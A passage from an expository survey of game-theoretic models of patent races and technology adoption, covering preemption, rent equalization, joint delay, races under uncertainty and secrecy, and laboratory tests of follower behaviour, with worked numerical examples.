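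A player must also be able to pay for its threat. Osborne returns to the race with three steps each and adds a rule that player 1's debt may never exceed 3, the amount it would have spent by winning without the rule. If player 1 takes one step, player 2 can now reply with a step of its own. Player 1 can then borrow only 2 more, but it needs a sprint to finish in one turn, and a sprint costs 4. If it takes another single step instead, player 2 sprints and wins. Player 1 therefore gives up after its first step, having wasted 1.

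Player 1 foresees this and does not start. Player 2 then reaches the finish in three single steps and keeps more than 3 of the prize. The limit changes the winner by removing a move that the original winner never had to make.

The same issue arises in patent races modeled as auctions. In *Patent Competition, Rent Dissipation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Leininger, 1988), an incumbent and an entrant with research budgets make successive bids. Their budgets help decide who wins and how much of the profit the bidding uses up. The entrant can win and make money even though the patent is worth less to it than to the incumbent. Leininger concluded that access to loans matters a great deal to how a patent system works. A firm's current research spending can therefore be a poor measure of its strength in a race, because its rivals may be responding to money it could raise but has not spent.

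### An incumbent that only has to block

An incumbent monopolist may have no use for a new patent except to keep it from a challenger. In a companion paper, *Patent Races and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1985), Harris and Vickers model this as an "asymmetrical race". The challenger wants to win the patent. The incumbent suffers a fixed loss if the challenger wins it, and is equally content if it wins the patent itself or if nobody does.

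A player that wants the prize must keep enough money to reach the finish after driving its rival away. The further it starts from the finish, the less it can afford to spend on driving the rival away, so its critical distances get closer together and eventually run out. The incumbent can stop running as soon as its rival gives up. It will therefore spend up to the whole value of its monopoly on a single dash to that point, however far away the finish is, so its critical distances are evenly spaced and never run out.

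Suppose, using Osborne's costs, that the challenger's prize is worth between 6 and 7, the incumbent stands to lose only between 4 and 5, and both are six steps from the finish line. If the challenger takes one step, the incumbent will spend 4 to sprint to four steps from the line, where it is safe. The challenger could secure the race by sprinting first, but it would spend 8 in total, more than the prize is worth. It therefore doesn't move. The incumbent spends nothing, and nobody makes the invention, although the challenger would have made it at a profit if left alone. In the ordinary race with the same values, the challenger would have won from this position.

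The incumbent in this race can keep its monopoly even when it has less at stake than the challenger, and it does not have to buy the patent, unlike the incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's auction. If the new technology is better than the old, the incumbent has a reason to win the race as well as to block the challenger. It then finishes the race if it is close enough to profit from doing so. Otherwise, it stays where it is and relies on its threat to deter the challenger.

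Harris and Vickers had to leave discounting out of the asymmetrical race to solve it, and this probably overstates the incumbent's advantage. That advantage is largest in the model when the finish is far away, but with discounting, the incumbent has less reason to spend effort preventing a loss many turns ahead. Discounting also makes a distant prize less attractive to the challenger, however, and Vickers could not establish how the two effects balance.

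Leading innovators tend to stay in front. Kiedaisch cites a review by Le Bas and Scellato of 33 studies, of which 25 found that firms' innovation was highly persistent and two found that it was not. This is more consistent with an incumbent that wants the new technology than with one that merely blocks rivals, because a purely defensive incumbent in a safe position would have no reason to innovate.

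### What the loser has to know

A player gives up at the start only if it knows where its rival is, what its rival can do and what its rival would be willing to pay. Each of these facts supports a different step of the argument.

Player 1's threat to speed up works only if player 1 can see that player 2 has moved. If moves were secret in the race with three steps each, player 2 could follow player 1's first step by taking two steps at once. Player 1, unaware of this, would take only its second step, and player 2 would then take its third and win, having spent 5. Player 1 could no longer safely take one step at a time, so the outcome in which one player does that and the other stays out would no longer hold.

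Even if the players see everything, neither can reach safety before the other has chosen when they move simultaneously. Vickers reports that the general race then has no equilibrium in definite choices, and that he and others failed to find one in random choices. An equilibrium in random choices had been found only for the simpler 1983 race, which has fixed steps. Harris and Vickers chose alternating moves largely because this made the problem solvable.

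When chance affects progress, a player in its safety zone is no longer certain to win. Grossman and Shapiro analysed a race in which each firm must complete two stages and luck determines how long each takes. The follower gives up only if drawing level would be worth less to it than the lowest expected cost of completing the missing stage. Otherwise it keeps working, though less hard than the leader. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found the same pattern in a longer contest. Vickers also considered another kind of luck, in which the players know the gap between them but not how far away the finish is. He showed that an equilibrium exists but could not say what it looks like.

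Finally, the loser has to know the winner's costs and motives. Osborne agrees with the 1983 paper that doubt about these could keep both players active for a while, and under his debt limit a little doubt is enough. Suppose that player 1 has just taken its first step in the race with three steps each, and player 2 does not know whether player 1 can borrow enough to sprint. If player 2 takes a step and player 1 can sprint, player 2 loses the step's cost of 1. If player 1 cannot sprint, player 2 goes on to win a prize worth 6.5 at a total cost of 3, for a profit of 3.5. Player 2 should therefore take the step if it thinks the chance that player 1 is short of money is more than about 22%.

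A full solution would also have to allow for bluffing, since player 1 might take the first step to look as if it could afford a sprint when it could not. Vickers thought in 1985 that such a race was too hard to solve. Ariel Rubinstein had recently added this kind of uncertainty to a far simpler bargaining game and found a great many equilibria where there had been only one.

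## 1985: Choosing when to adopt a new technology

If a technology already exists and anyone can buy it, a firm only has to decide when to buy. Waiting saves money if the price is falling, but a rival may buy first and take most of the profit in the meantime. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, asked what happens when two firms can immediately see and respond to each other's purchases. They found that the threat of preemption can eliminate the entire advantage of being first. But if there is little to gain by going first, both firms may adopt late and at the same time.

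### What a firm gets by going first, second or together

Suppose two firms can enter an empty market, where neither earns anything until it installs a new machine. The first to adopt earns $4 million a year while it is alone, and once both have adopted, each earns $1 million a year. The machine costs $100 million at date 0 and its price falls continuously at 10% a year, so after t years it costs 100e^(−0.1t) million dollars. The discount rate is also 10% a year.

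A firm that briefly delays buying a machine saves money at a rate of 20% of the price per year, 10% because the price falls and 10% because the firm keeps its money longer. But it loses the profit the machine would have added during the delay. It should therefore buy when the price has fallen to five times the yearly profit the machine would add, since the saving from waiting then equals the lost profit.

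A firm whose rival already has the machine would add $1 million a year to its income by buying one, so it waits until the price falls to $5 million, at date 30.0. It then pays $5 million for an income worth $10 million, and the gain of $5 million is worth $0.25 million at date 0. A firm that was certain to be first would add $4 million a year and buy when the price was $20 million, at date 16.1. All payoffs from here on are in millions of dollars, valued at date 0.

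Three functions describe the game until somebody adopts. L(t) is what a firm gets if it alone moves first at date t, F(t) is what it gets if its rival does, and M(t) is what each gets if both move together. L and F assume that the follower then chooses its own best date. With x = e^(−0.1t), and for dates up to 30.0, the empty market gives

L(t) = 40x − 100x² − 1.5

F(t) = 0.25

M(t) = 10x − 100x².

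In the first line, 40x is the value of earning 4 a year forever from date t, 100x² is the price of the machine, and 1.5 is what the leader loses when the follower arrives at date 30.0. F is constant because the follower earns nothing before date 30.0, no matter when the leader moved.

| Date | L: first | F: second | M: together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −14.0 | 0.25 | −30.7 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −8.75 |
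| 13 | 1.97 | 0.25 | −4.70 |
| 16.1 | 2.50 | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 20 | 2.08 | 0.25 | −0.48 |
| 30.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Very early, the machine costs so much that a firm would rather follow than lead, but from date 10.5 to date 30.0 it would rather lead. Adopting at the same time is the worst outcome at every date before 30.0, because each firm then pays a high price for only half the market.

### Dates fixed in advance

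In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) had analysed the same trade-off for two firms that commit to their adoption dates at the start. In the empty market, one firm then adopts at date 16.1 and gets a payoff of 2.5, while the other adopts at date 30.0 and gets 0.25.

Two identical firms therefore end up with very different profits, and the one that earns less cannot raise its profit by changing its adoption date. If it switched to date 16.0, its rival would still adopt at 16.1, because the rival's plan is fixed. The two would share the market almost from the beginning, and the firm that moved first would lose about 2.0.

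New technologies usually spread through an industry gradually. A companion paper, *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* (Reinganum, 1981), shows that firms can adopt one after another even when they are identical and have perfect information, so late adopters need not be smaller or less well informed. The result requires only that the technology be worth less to a firm when more of its rivals already have it. Firms continue to adopt in sequence even as their number grows without limit.

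### Why the dates unravel

The precommitted dates are no longer an equilibrium once firms can see each other's purchases. Suppose the second firm adopts at date 16.0. If the first still went ahead at 16.1, it would be paying about $20 million for an extra $1 million a year, so it waits until date 30.0. By adopting just before its rival, the second firm swaps places with it and raises its own payoff from 0.25 to almost 2.5.

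The rival can foresee this and would rather adopt at 15.9. The other firm would then prefer 15.8, and so on. Each step slightly reduces the leader's payoff because the machine is more expensive at earlier dates, but leading is still better than following. The process stops at date 10.5, when the machine costs $35 million and L equals F. Adopting any earlier would be worth less than waiting until date 30.0. In equilibrium, one firm adopts at 10.5, the other adopts at 30.0, and each gets 0.25.

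Competition to be first makes the first adoption earlier until leading is worth no more than following. This is called rent equalization, where "rent" means the profit a firm makes beyond its costs. The follower's adoption date and payoff do not change, but the leader adopts 5.6 years sooner than it would like. The leader gains 6.0 in extra profit from those years but pays 8.25 more for the machine, so its payoff drops by 2.25. Customers may benefit from having the product sooner, but the firms' payoffs do not include that benefit.

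The difference comes from whether firms can see each other's moves, since an irreversible purchase deters a rival only if the rival learns of it in time to change its plans. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, describe Reinganum's game as one with unobservable actions. They also cite a 1984 paper in which Richard Gilbert and Richard Harris found a similar contrast for firms that add capacity in large blocks. Those firms make profits when they cannot see each other's moves, but in some equilibria with visible moves they make none.

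The unraveling also requires that a firm can threaten to preempt without spending anything. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler report that Mills showed in 1988 what happens when a firm has to invest in several steps spread over time. The firm must pay for the early steps to make its threat credible, and the leader can then earn almost as much as a monopolist. In the empty market, by contrast, the follower drives the leader's profit down without spending anything before date 30.0, because it could buy the whole machine at any moment.

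### When both firms would rather wait

In an empty market, a firm without the machine loses nothing when its rival adopts, because it was earning nothing. The next example is an established market in which each firm already earns $3 million a year. If one adopts, its profit rises to $7 million and the other's falls to $1.5 million. If both adopt, each earns $5 million. The price of the machine and the discount rate are unchanged.

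Adopting would now raise the follower's profit by $3.5 million a year, so it buys when the price reaches $17.5 million, at date 17.4 rather than 30.0. A firm certain to be first would raise its profit by $4 million a year and would again choose date 16.1. It would then be the only adopter for just 1.3 years, and its payoff would be 30.5.

Preemption is still an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to adopt at the first profitable moment, the first adoption comes earlier, at date 9.8, the second comes at 17.4, and each firm gets $27.4 million. Both would be better off if nobody had invented the machine, because each would then earn $3 million a year forever, which is worth $30 million.

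But in another equilibrium, both firms wait until date 23.0 and adopt together. Joint adoption adds $2 million a year to each firm's profit, so both would like to buy when the price reaches $10 million. Each firm's payoff is then 31.0. A firm that adopted earlier would do best at date 16.1, but its rival would respond at 17.4, leaving the first firm with 30.5. So neither firm has a reason to adopt early if it expects the other to keep waiting.

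The general condition compares the best joint date with the best early move. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, writes it as

M(T̂₂) ≥ L(T₁*),

where T̂₂ is the date at which moving together is worth most and T₁* is the date at which leading is worth most before the follower's own date. If the condition holds, as in the established market (31.0 against 30.5), late joint adoption is an equilibrium alongside preemption. If it fails, as in the empty market (0.25 against 2.5), Fudenberg and Tirole's analysis leaves only preemption. The same comparison appears in later models in which an early move can cause a disaster that hits both players.

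Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler note that joint delay is impossible when a firm's profit before adopting does not depend on how many others have adopted. A firm then gains the same amount by adopting whether it adopts jointly or as the follower, so the best joint date is the same as the follower's date. L, F and M are all equal on that date, and L was higher earlier. Joint delay can therefore be worthwhile only if adoption reduces the profit of a rival that has not yet adopted. In the established market, the first adoption halves the rival's income, which also leads the rival to adopt sooner.

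In the established market, the ability to react protects a profitable arrangement, whereas in the empty market it destroyed one, because a firm that saw its rival move first would stay out for years. If the firms had to fix their dates in advance and one chose 23.0, the other would adopt at 16.1 instead of waiting, since it would then be alone for 6.9 years and get a payoff of 32.0. With precommitment, the firms would therefore adopt at 16.1 and 17.4, for payoffs of 30.5 and 30.1. Both do better when each knows that the other will respond quickly. In Reinganum's model, by contrast, firms always adopt at different dates.

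Joint adoption at any date from 17.7 to 23.0 can be an equilibrium, and 23.0 is the best of these dates. From 17.7 onward, adopting together gives each firm at least the 30.5 it could get by adopting first. After 23.0, each firm would rather adopt immediately than wait, because it knows the other would follow at once.

Equilibrium alone does not determine which of these outcomes will occur. Both firms prefer date 23.0, so they have a reason to settle on it, but a firm that doubts that its rival will wait that long may still start the race. Steg found further equilibria in this range that Fudenberg and Tirole had missed. In these, from some date on, each firm thinks that its rival may adopt at any moment, with a probability just high enough to make waiting no better than adopting. If this begins at date 14 in the established market, each firm's hazard rate of adoption starts at about 0.25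 a year and falls to zero by date 16.1. There is a 57% chance that neither has adopted by then, in which case both adopt at date 17.7. Each firm's expected payoff is 30.3, less than from patient waiting but much more than from preemption.

### Two firms that move at the same moment

It is surprisingly hard to write down strategies that produce rent equalization. In the empty market, they must give a firm a reason to adopt at exactly date 10.5. L is rising then, so a firm would gain by waiting a little longer unless its rival were about to adopt. The rival must therefore be very likely to adopt immediately after 10.5. But if both firms were certain to adopt at 10.5, each would lose 8.75.

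The obvious remedy is to let each firm adopt at random. A firm that waits for a moment gains as L rises, but if its rival moves in that moment, it loses the difference between L and F. The two balance if the rival's hazard rate is

L′(t) / [L(t) − F(t)],

where L′(t) is the speed at which L rises. Just after date 10.5, L − F is almost zero but L′ is not, so this rate is enormous. In the empty market it is about 12 a year one month after date 10.5 and about 365 a year one day after. Added up from date 10.5, the hazard is infinite. A firm with an infinite accumulated hazard adopts at date 10.5 with certainty, so both firms would adopt together, which is the outcome they were trying to avoid. Steg shows that ordinary random strategies cannot support the preemption equilibrium for this reason.

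The trouble arises because continuous-time models lose information. Fudenberg and Tirole illustrated this with a game called grab-the-dollar. A dollar lies on a table, and in each round two players decide whether to grab it. A player who grabs alone keeps it, but if both grab, each pays a fine of a dollar. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player grabs with probability 1/2 in every round. One player therefore grabs alone with probability 1/2, both grab with probability 1/4, and neither grabs with probability 1/4, in which case they play another round. The probability that the game eventually ends with both players grabbing is 1/3.

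As the rounds get shorter, the odds in each round stay the same, but more rounds fit into the first second. Each player therefore becomes almost certain to grab within that second if the other has not. In the limit, an ordinary continuous-time strategy specifies only that each player grabs at the start with probability 1. Taken literally, this means that both always grab and pay the fine, whereas in the true limit they grab simultaneously only a third of the time.

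Fudenberg and Tirole's solution was to add the missing information back. Their strategies specify, besides the probability that a firm has adopted by each date, what Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, describes as the "intensity" with which it adopts. One can picture the clock stopping at date t while the firms play as many rounds as they need. In each round, each firm adopts with probability α. A firm that adopts gets M if its rival does the same and L otherwise. A firm that waits expects F whatever happens, since either its rival moves now or the firms play again from a position that is worth F to both. The firm is indifferent if

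αM + (1 − α)L = F, or α = (L − F) / (L − M).

At date 16.1 in the empty market, this gives α = 2.25/4.5 = 0.5. Exactly one firm adopts in the end with probability 2/3, and both adopt by mistake with probability α/(2 − α) = 1/3. Each firm is therefore equally likely to get 2.5 from leading, 0.25 from following, or −2.0 when both adopt. The average is 0.25, the same as the payoff from following, because the risk that both adopt cancels the gain from leading.

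In equilibrium, these mistakes do not happen if the machine is available from the beginning. At date 10.5, L equals F, so α is zero. The chance of a collision falls to zero as α does, and each firm is equally likely to be the one that adopts. But if the machine arrived unexpectedly at date 16.1, both firms would want it immediately, and a third of the time both would buy it and regret it. If it arrived at date 20, they would collide 56% of the time, though each would then lose only 0.48.

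Three decades later, Steg proved that this construction matches what firms would do if they could act only at separate but closely spaced dates, which the 1985 paper had not proved. On any grid of dates, the game has exactly one symmetric subgame-perfect equilibrium, and as the grid becomes finer, the equilibrium outcome approaches the one Fudenberg and Tirole described.

How close the two are depends on how often firms can act. If the firms in the empty market decide once a year, Steg's formulas give each a 6% chance of adopting in year 11, the first year in which leading pays, and a 16% chance in year 12. The median date of the first adoption is year 13, and the chance that both adopt in the same year is 15%. If they decide daily, the median date is about seven weeks after date 10.5, and the chance that both adopt on the same day is below 1%. Slower decisions let the firms buy later and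 at a lower price but make simultaneous adoption more likely, so the expected payoff is 0.25 in either case.

Other equilibria on a grid are asymmetric. For instance, the firms may take turns, with one ready to adopt on even dates and the other on odd dates, so the outcome depends on whose turn comes first.

*Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (Simon and Stinchcombe, 1989) instead treats a continuous-time strategy as a set of instructions for playing on any time grid, and defines the outcome as the limit as the grid becomes finer. Firms cannot randomize in this framework, so if both want to move first, they need another way to avoid adopting at the same time. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler add a coin toss that lets only one firm succeed if both try to adopt at the same instant. The other can then follow immediately or wait. With two firms, this produces the same first adoption date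 and the same payoffs as the 1985 solution, but it rules out mistaken joint adoption by assumption. That assumption is reasonable when a seller has one machine in stock, but less so when any number of firms can buy the technology at once.

Tsay (2012), in a comment also titled *Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology*, showed that the 1985 paper's assumptions do not guarantee that a preemption equilibrium exists. The empty and established markets both have such an equilibrium because they satisfy the conditions that Steg uses.

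### How long a joint delay can last

Joint adoption at the late date in the established market depends on each firm being able to respond instantly to its rival. If firms could act only once a month, each would gain slightly by adopting a month before date 23.0, because its rival could not respond until the following month. The gain would be about $17,000, valued at date 0, on a payoff of $31 million.

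If the firms are fully rational, even this is enough to end the arrangement. If each firm expects the other to adopt a month early, it would rather adopt two months early, and the agreed date moves back towards 17.4. Joint adoption at 17.4 would be worth 30.4 to each firm, less than the 30.5 from leading at date 16.1, so the firms start to preempt each other. Steg proves that on any grid, both firms adopt immediately at every date after the follower's date. Late joint adoption is therefore never an exact equilibrium on a grid. As the periods get shorter, the firms' payoffs in the symmetric equilibrium fall towards 27.4.

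It can still be an approximate equilibrium, in which firms ignore gains below some small amount. Simon and Stinchcombe proved more generally that for any equilibrium in continuous time and any tolerance, however small, every sufficiently fine grid has an approximate equilibrium close to the continuous-time one. With a delay of one month, firms must pass up $17,000 to protect an arrangement worth millions to them, which seems a modest requirement. With a delay of a year, they must pass up about $200,000.

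In the established market, a short lag lets both firms relax, because neither can gain much before the other catches up. In the 1983 race with a delay, a short lag let only the leader relax.

### Three or more firms

With more than two firms, the first adoption starts another race among the rest. With a third firm in the empty market, and three adopters earning $0.5 million a year each, the last firm waits until the price is $2.5 million, at date 36.9. The other two race for second place, so the second adoption comes earlier, at date 25.9. Knowing this, all three race to be first, and the first adoption comes at date 11.2. Each firm gets 0.0625.

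Even with a third firm competing, the first adoption comes later than in the two-firm game, where it comes at year 10.5. The race for second place shortens the time the leader has the technology to itself from 19.5 years to 14.7, so leading is worth less and firms compete less to be first.

If second place is attractive enough, no firm spends any time as the only adopter. Suppose two adopters earn $3 million a year each instead of $1 million, with everything else unchanged. The race for second place then brings the second adoption forward to date 12.9. A firm that wanted the market to itself would have to adopt even earlier, when each additional year alone would bring in about 1.1 and add about 1.5 to the cost of the machine. No firm wants to do that, so two firms adopt together at date 12.9 and the third follows at date 36.9. Both firms find the machine worth buying at date 12.9 even though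 the other buys it too, so their joint adoption is neither a mistake nor an agreement to wait.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler prove that such clusters form whenever the race for the next place would push adoption earlier than the date a firm would choose if it could hold the current place forever. This happens when profits fall only slightly from one adopter to the next. With more than three firms, a cluster can include more than two of them and can occur anywhere in the sequence except at the end.

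Researchers had found that once one firm adopted a technology, its rivals tended to adopt it sooner, as with automatic teller machines at banks, optical scanners in grocery stores and computer-controlled machine tools. They took this as a sign that firms learn from each other or benefit from each other's purchases. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that preemption can also bunch adoptions together, even if every firm has nothing to learn from the others and each purchase only hurts its rivals. Researchers therefore can't tell from the timing of adoptions alone whether learning or rivalry caused the bunching.

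All the firms in these three-firm examples get the same payoff, but only because a firm earns nothing until it adopts. Each race then has a single outcome, and the last firm to adopt gets the same amount no matter when the others moved. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that rent equalization need not hold for more than two firms. If each adoption also reduces the profits of the firms still waiting, the last two firms may face the same situation as in the established market, where they could either race or wait together. The first adopter would do much better if the other two waited. If they would race after an early first adoption but wait after a later one, the value of leading can jump at some date from below the value of following to well above it. No firm wants to lead before the jump, and the firm that leads just after it can earn more than its rivals.

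## 1987 to 2025: Chance, secrecy and tests of the predictions

In the deterministic race model of 1985, a follower gives up at once because nothing can go wrong for the leader. From 1987 on, economists added chance to every step of the race and let the prize change in value and rivals hide their progress. They also began to test the predictions on people playing for money and on real firms.

### When every step depends on luck

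Harris and Vickers called their 1987 race a tug-of-war. Two firms pull a marker along a line of steps, and the one that gets it to its own end wins the prize. At every moment both firms choose how hard to work, and a firm's effort is its hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that it moves the marker one step its way. Both pay for their effort until one of them gains a step, as in Lee and Wilde's model, and then they choose again.

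Hammond (2022), in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*, sets out the solution for a cost of effort that rises with its square. With every step the leader gains, the ratio of its effort to the follower's doubles. Suppose that a firm wins a prize of 100 by getting three steps ahead, and that neither firm discounts the future. If the effort of level firms counts as 100, the symmetric equilibrium looks like this:

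| Leader's lead | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's value | Follower's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (level) | 100 | 100 | 50% | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| One step | 100 | 50 | 81% | 52.2 | 4.5 |
| Two steps | 50 | 12.5 | 96% | 84.1 | 0.5 |

A firm works in proportion to how much its next step would raise the value of its position. A follower one step behind would gain 15.9 by drawing level, while the leader would gain 31.8 by going two steps ahead, so the leader works twice as hard. If both always worked equally hard, the follower would win a third of the time. Because its smaller gain discourages it, the follower wins only 19% of the time. Its position is still worth 4.5, whereas in the 1983 race with a delay every position behind the leader is worth nothing.

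Rasmusen (1989), in *A Theory of Rivalry*, gives the simplest explanation of why a lead should be a stronger incentive than a deficit. In a contest with a single round, the leader and the follower work equally hard, because the leader is defending exactly what the follower is trying to take. When more rounds are to come, a follower that draws level must then work harder, since both firms work hardest when they are level, while a leader that stays ahead avoids that extra effort.

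Small differences between players can still matter when chance is involved. Hammond analyses a close relative of the tug-of-war in which each player stakes money on every turn and moves the marker with a probability equal to its share of the stakes. His calculations indicate that, on a long board, a difference of about 0.01% between the players' prizes is enough to decide which of them dominates. The player with the larger prize stakes slightly more each turn, the small advantages add up, and the other player, anticipating this, stakes almost nothing. The game in *Racing with Uncertainty* also has equilibria in which identical firms behave differently, so the table describes only one way of playing it.

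A firm in a tug-of-war can lose all the ground it has gained. In Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race, a firm keeps any stage it has completed, but the pattern of effort is similar. The figures here again assume quadratic costs, with no fixed costs or discounting, and each firm's effort at the start of the race is indexed to 100. When one firm completes the first stage, its effort rises to 106 and its rival's falls to 70. If the rival then catches up, both firms' efforts rise to 186.

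Grossman and Shapiro proved that both firms always speed up when the follower draws level. They could not prove that a firm speeds up when it takes the lead, because being closer to the finish makes effort more attractive but having a slower rival makes it less necessary. In their simulations, the new leader usually did speed up, and a firm that fell behind never did. The follower was most likely to quit when fixed costs or the discount rate were high or the prize was small.

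Since level firms compete so hard, a leader can have good reason not to share what it knows, even for a fee. In the example, the leader's position is worth 62% of the prize and the follower's 8%. If the leader licensed its first-stage result to the follower, each position would be worth 33%, so together the firms would lose about four percentage points. Sharing spares the follower the cost of repeating the work, but it also guarantees hard competition in the second stage, which the leader might have avoided by finishing first. Grossman and Shapiro found that licensing is profitable when the firms are impatient, or when extra effort in a single laboratory is very expensive, because a second laboratory is then more useful. A joint venture for the first stage can lower the partners' profits for the same reason.

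### When followers work harder

In both of these races, a firm's past work matters only by moving it to the next step, and each step on its own is still memoryless. Doraszelski let past work count continuously. A firm that makes effort u and has accumulated knowledge z makes the discovery at the hazard rate

λu + γz^ψ,

where λ and γ measure how productive current effort and past knowledge are. The exponent ψ determines whether each further unit of knowledge adds less to the hazard rate than the one before (ψ < 1), the same amount (ψ = 1) or more (ψ > 1). Knowledge may also decay, as when researchers leave.

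The leader can now ease off, because its stock of knowledge may produce the discovery even if it does little new work. The follower lacks such a stock, so if returns to knowledge are constant or diminishing, it spends more than the leader and the gap narrows. If returns are increasing, a firm with little knowledge has less reason to invest than one with a lot, so a follower may hold back at first and begin to catch up only once it has learned enough.

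The equations have no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved them numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameters. The follower always outspent the leader with constant returns, but with increasing returns (ψ = 2) it did so at every position in only 13% of the combinations.

A follower can narrow the leader's advantage in knowledge and still be unlikely to win. In one example with constant returns, a firm starts with one and a half times the knowledge it would hold in the long run, and its rival starts with none. The rival works harder throughout and closes much of the gap, but it wins only about 28% of the time, so the leader can safely put in less effort.

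This reversal depends on a hazard rate that adds current effort to past knowledge, so that a firm with enough knowledge could stop all research and still expect a discovery. Doraszelski acknowledges that if the two were multiplied instead, knowledge would be useless without current work, the leader would have more reason to keep going, and the older pattern might return. The pattern of a race therefore depends partly on whether a project can succeed from experiments already under way, as when a laboratory is waiting for cultures to grow, or needs fresh work.

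### A prize of uncertain value

A firm may also hesitate because it does not know what the patent will be worth. Weeds combined the patent race with real options theory, which treats the chance to make an irreversible investment as a valuable option that a firm gives up by investing. In her model, the patent's value fluctuates randomly. Each firm decides when to pay a fixed sum K to start research, and then makes the discovery at a hazard rate h.

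Suppose the patent's value has no trend and research has no running costs. A firm with no rival should start when the patent is worth

[β / (β − 1)] · K · (r + h) / h, where β = ½ · [1 + √(1 + 8r/σ²)].

Here r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the patent's value fluctuates. The part after the first bracket is the value at which research breaks even. With K = 10, a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and a discount rate of 4%, the break-even value is 12. If σ is 20% a year, β is 2, so the firm waits until the patent is worth twice that, or 24. Waiting lets it avoid paying 10 for a patent that then loses its value.

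A rival can lead a firm to abandon this caution. In Weeds's model with two firms and the same figures, the first firm starts research when the patent is worth 12.6, barely above break-even, and the second waits until it is worth 29.3. The logic is the same as in Fudenberg and Tirole's empty market, except that the patent's value rises, whereas in their model the machine's price falls.

More uncertainty can have the opposite effect. If σ is 50% instead of 20%, a firm alone would wait until the patent was worth 59, but two firms can both wait until it is worth 108. With low uncertainty, a firm that starts at 24 has no competitor until the patent is worth 29.3. With high uncertainty, a rival would join at any value above 45, so a firm that started at 59 would face competition immediately and gain nothing from being first. Both firms do better if the race starts later. Weeds compares them to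 long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody breaks away near the end.

Like joint adoption in the established market, this delay is one of several equilibria and depends on each firm seeing the other's move and responding at once. In the model, rivalry need not speed up research, even when only the winner gets anything.

### Rivals that hide their progress

In the models described so far, each firm knows how much progress its rival has made. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) drops that assumption. Two firms work on an innovation in secret. Improvements arrive at random moments and vary in size, and either firm may end the race at any time by patenting what it has. Waiting might bring a better innovation, but the rival may patent first.

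A firm learns only that its rival has not patented yet. Hopenhayn and Squintani found equilibria in which each firm patents as soon as its innovation is better than a threshold that falls over time. A firm can therefore infer that its rival's innovation is still below the current threshold, but the rival is more likely to be close to it as time passes. Both firms grow more nervous that the other will patent first, so they become willing to patent weaker innovations.

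If progress were public, the race would usually end sooner. A firm that saw its rival nearing the threshold for patenting would patent slightly earlier, the rival would anticipate this and patent earlier still, and the threshold would keep falling, much as adoption dates moved earlier in the 1985 model. Secrecy interrupts this because a firm cannot preempt a move it does not see coming. Even with secrecy, when each firm's payoff depends only on its own innovation, the race ends sooner than the firms would choose if they shared their information and profits.

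Stronger patents may even slow disclosure in this model. They raise the value of what a firm already has, but also the value of a further improvement. If research is expensive enough compared with developing the result, the second effect is larger and firms wait longer.

Scientists with a new idea face a similar choice between publishing now and spending time improving it. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) models two researchers who each have a breakthrough at a random time that the other cannot observe. Each then decides how long to let the idea mature, and whoever publishes second gets nothing. If the researchers are identical, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which each waits until the rate at which the idea is gaining value has fallen to the hazard rate of being scooped.

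A simple case gives a formula. Let breakthroughs arrive at a constant hazard rate λ, and let an idea that has matured for m years have a quality of 1 − e^(−gm), where g is the speed of development. Both researchers then publish at a quality of

g / (g + λ).

If g is 1 and each researcher has a breakthrough every two years on average (λ = 0.5), they wait 1.1 years and publish at 67% of full quality. If breakthroughs come twice as often, they wait about eight months and publish at 50%. If development also becomes twice as fast, quality returns to 67%, even though they wait less than seven months.

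Getting better at finding ideas therefore lowers the quality of each result, while getting better at developing them raises it. Bobtcheff and colleagues add that a rising patent rate can be a misleading sign of productivity, because it may partly reflect rivals rushing unfinished work. When researchers differ in ability, the more capable one always waits longer, whether they are better at finding ideas or at developing them.

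In this race, unlike the 1983 race with a delay, nobody knows who is ahead, so no one gives up. The danger is that someone finishes too early, rather than that one competitor gains a monopoly.

### Do followers give up?

The theory thus allows several predictions about what a follower will do, from quitting at once to working harder than the leader. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested the 1987 prediction that leaders work harder than followers and that effort peaks when the two are close. In his version, the first player to achieve ten advances won. Players could spend up to half the value of the prize and kept whatever they did not spend.

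Tied players did invest more as the finish approached, but players in general also invested more as they progressed, which the theory does not explain. Leaders invested more than followers only when the gap was large, and the contest did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

Zizzo's experiment differed from the model in ways that may explain some of the mismatch between prediction and behaviour. Hammond points out that the limit on spending gave players a reason to save money for later rounds, which is absent from the theory. Players also paid a fixed amount for each round's effort, whereas in the model a firm pays for effort for as long as the step takes, so harder work by either side reduces how long it pays.

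In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran a closer test of the deterministic race of 1983. Ninety-four people in Montreal played 470 races in pairs. In each round a player could take no step, one step for 0.2 or two steps for 0.8. The first to reach 16 points won 20. When both players invested in the same round, each gained an extra point, which stood for what firms learn from each other's research. Pairs started level, two points apart or four apart, and either far from the finish or halfway there.

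As the theory predicted, players who started ahead usually won, in about 95% of cases. Effort also followed the predicted order. It was highest among players who were level, lower among leaders and lowest among followers.

In theory, a follower two or more points behind should do nothing, but followers did not quit. On a scale from 0 to 2, they averaged 0.84 in the long races and 0.96 in the short ones. Leaders averaged about 1.5, when they should have taken single steps once their lead was safe. As a result, pairs that started apart wasted money on a contest that in theory should not take place, although they wasted less than pairs that started level.

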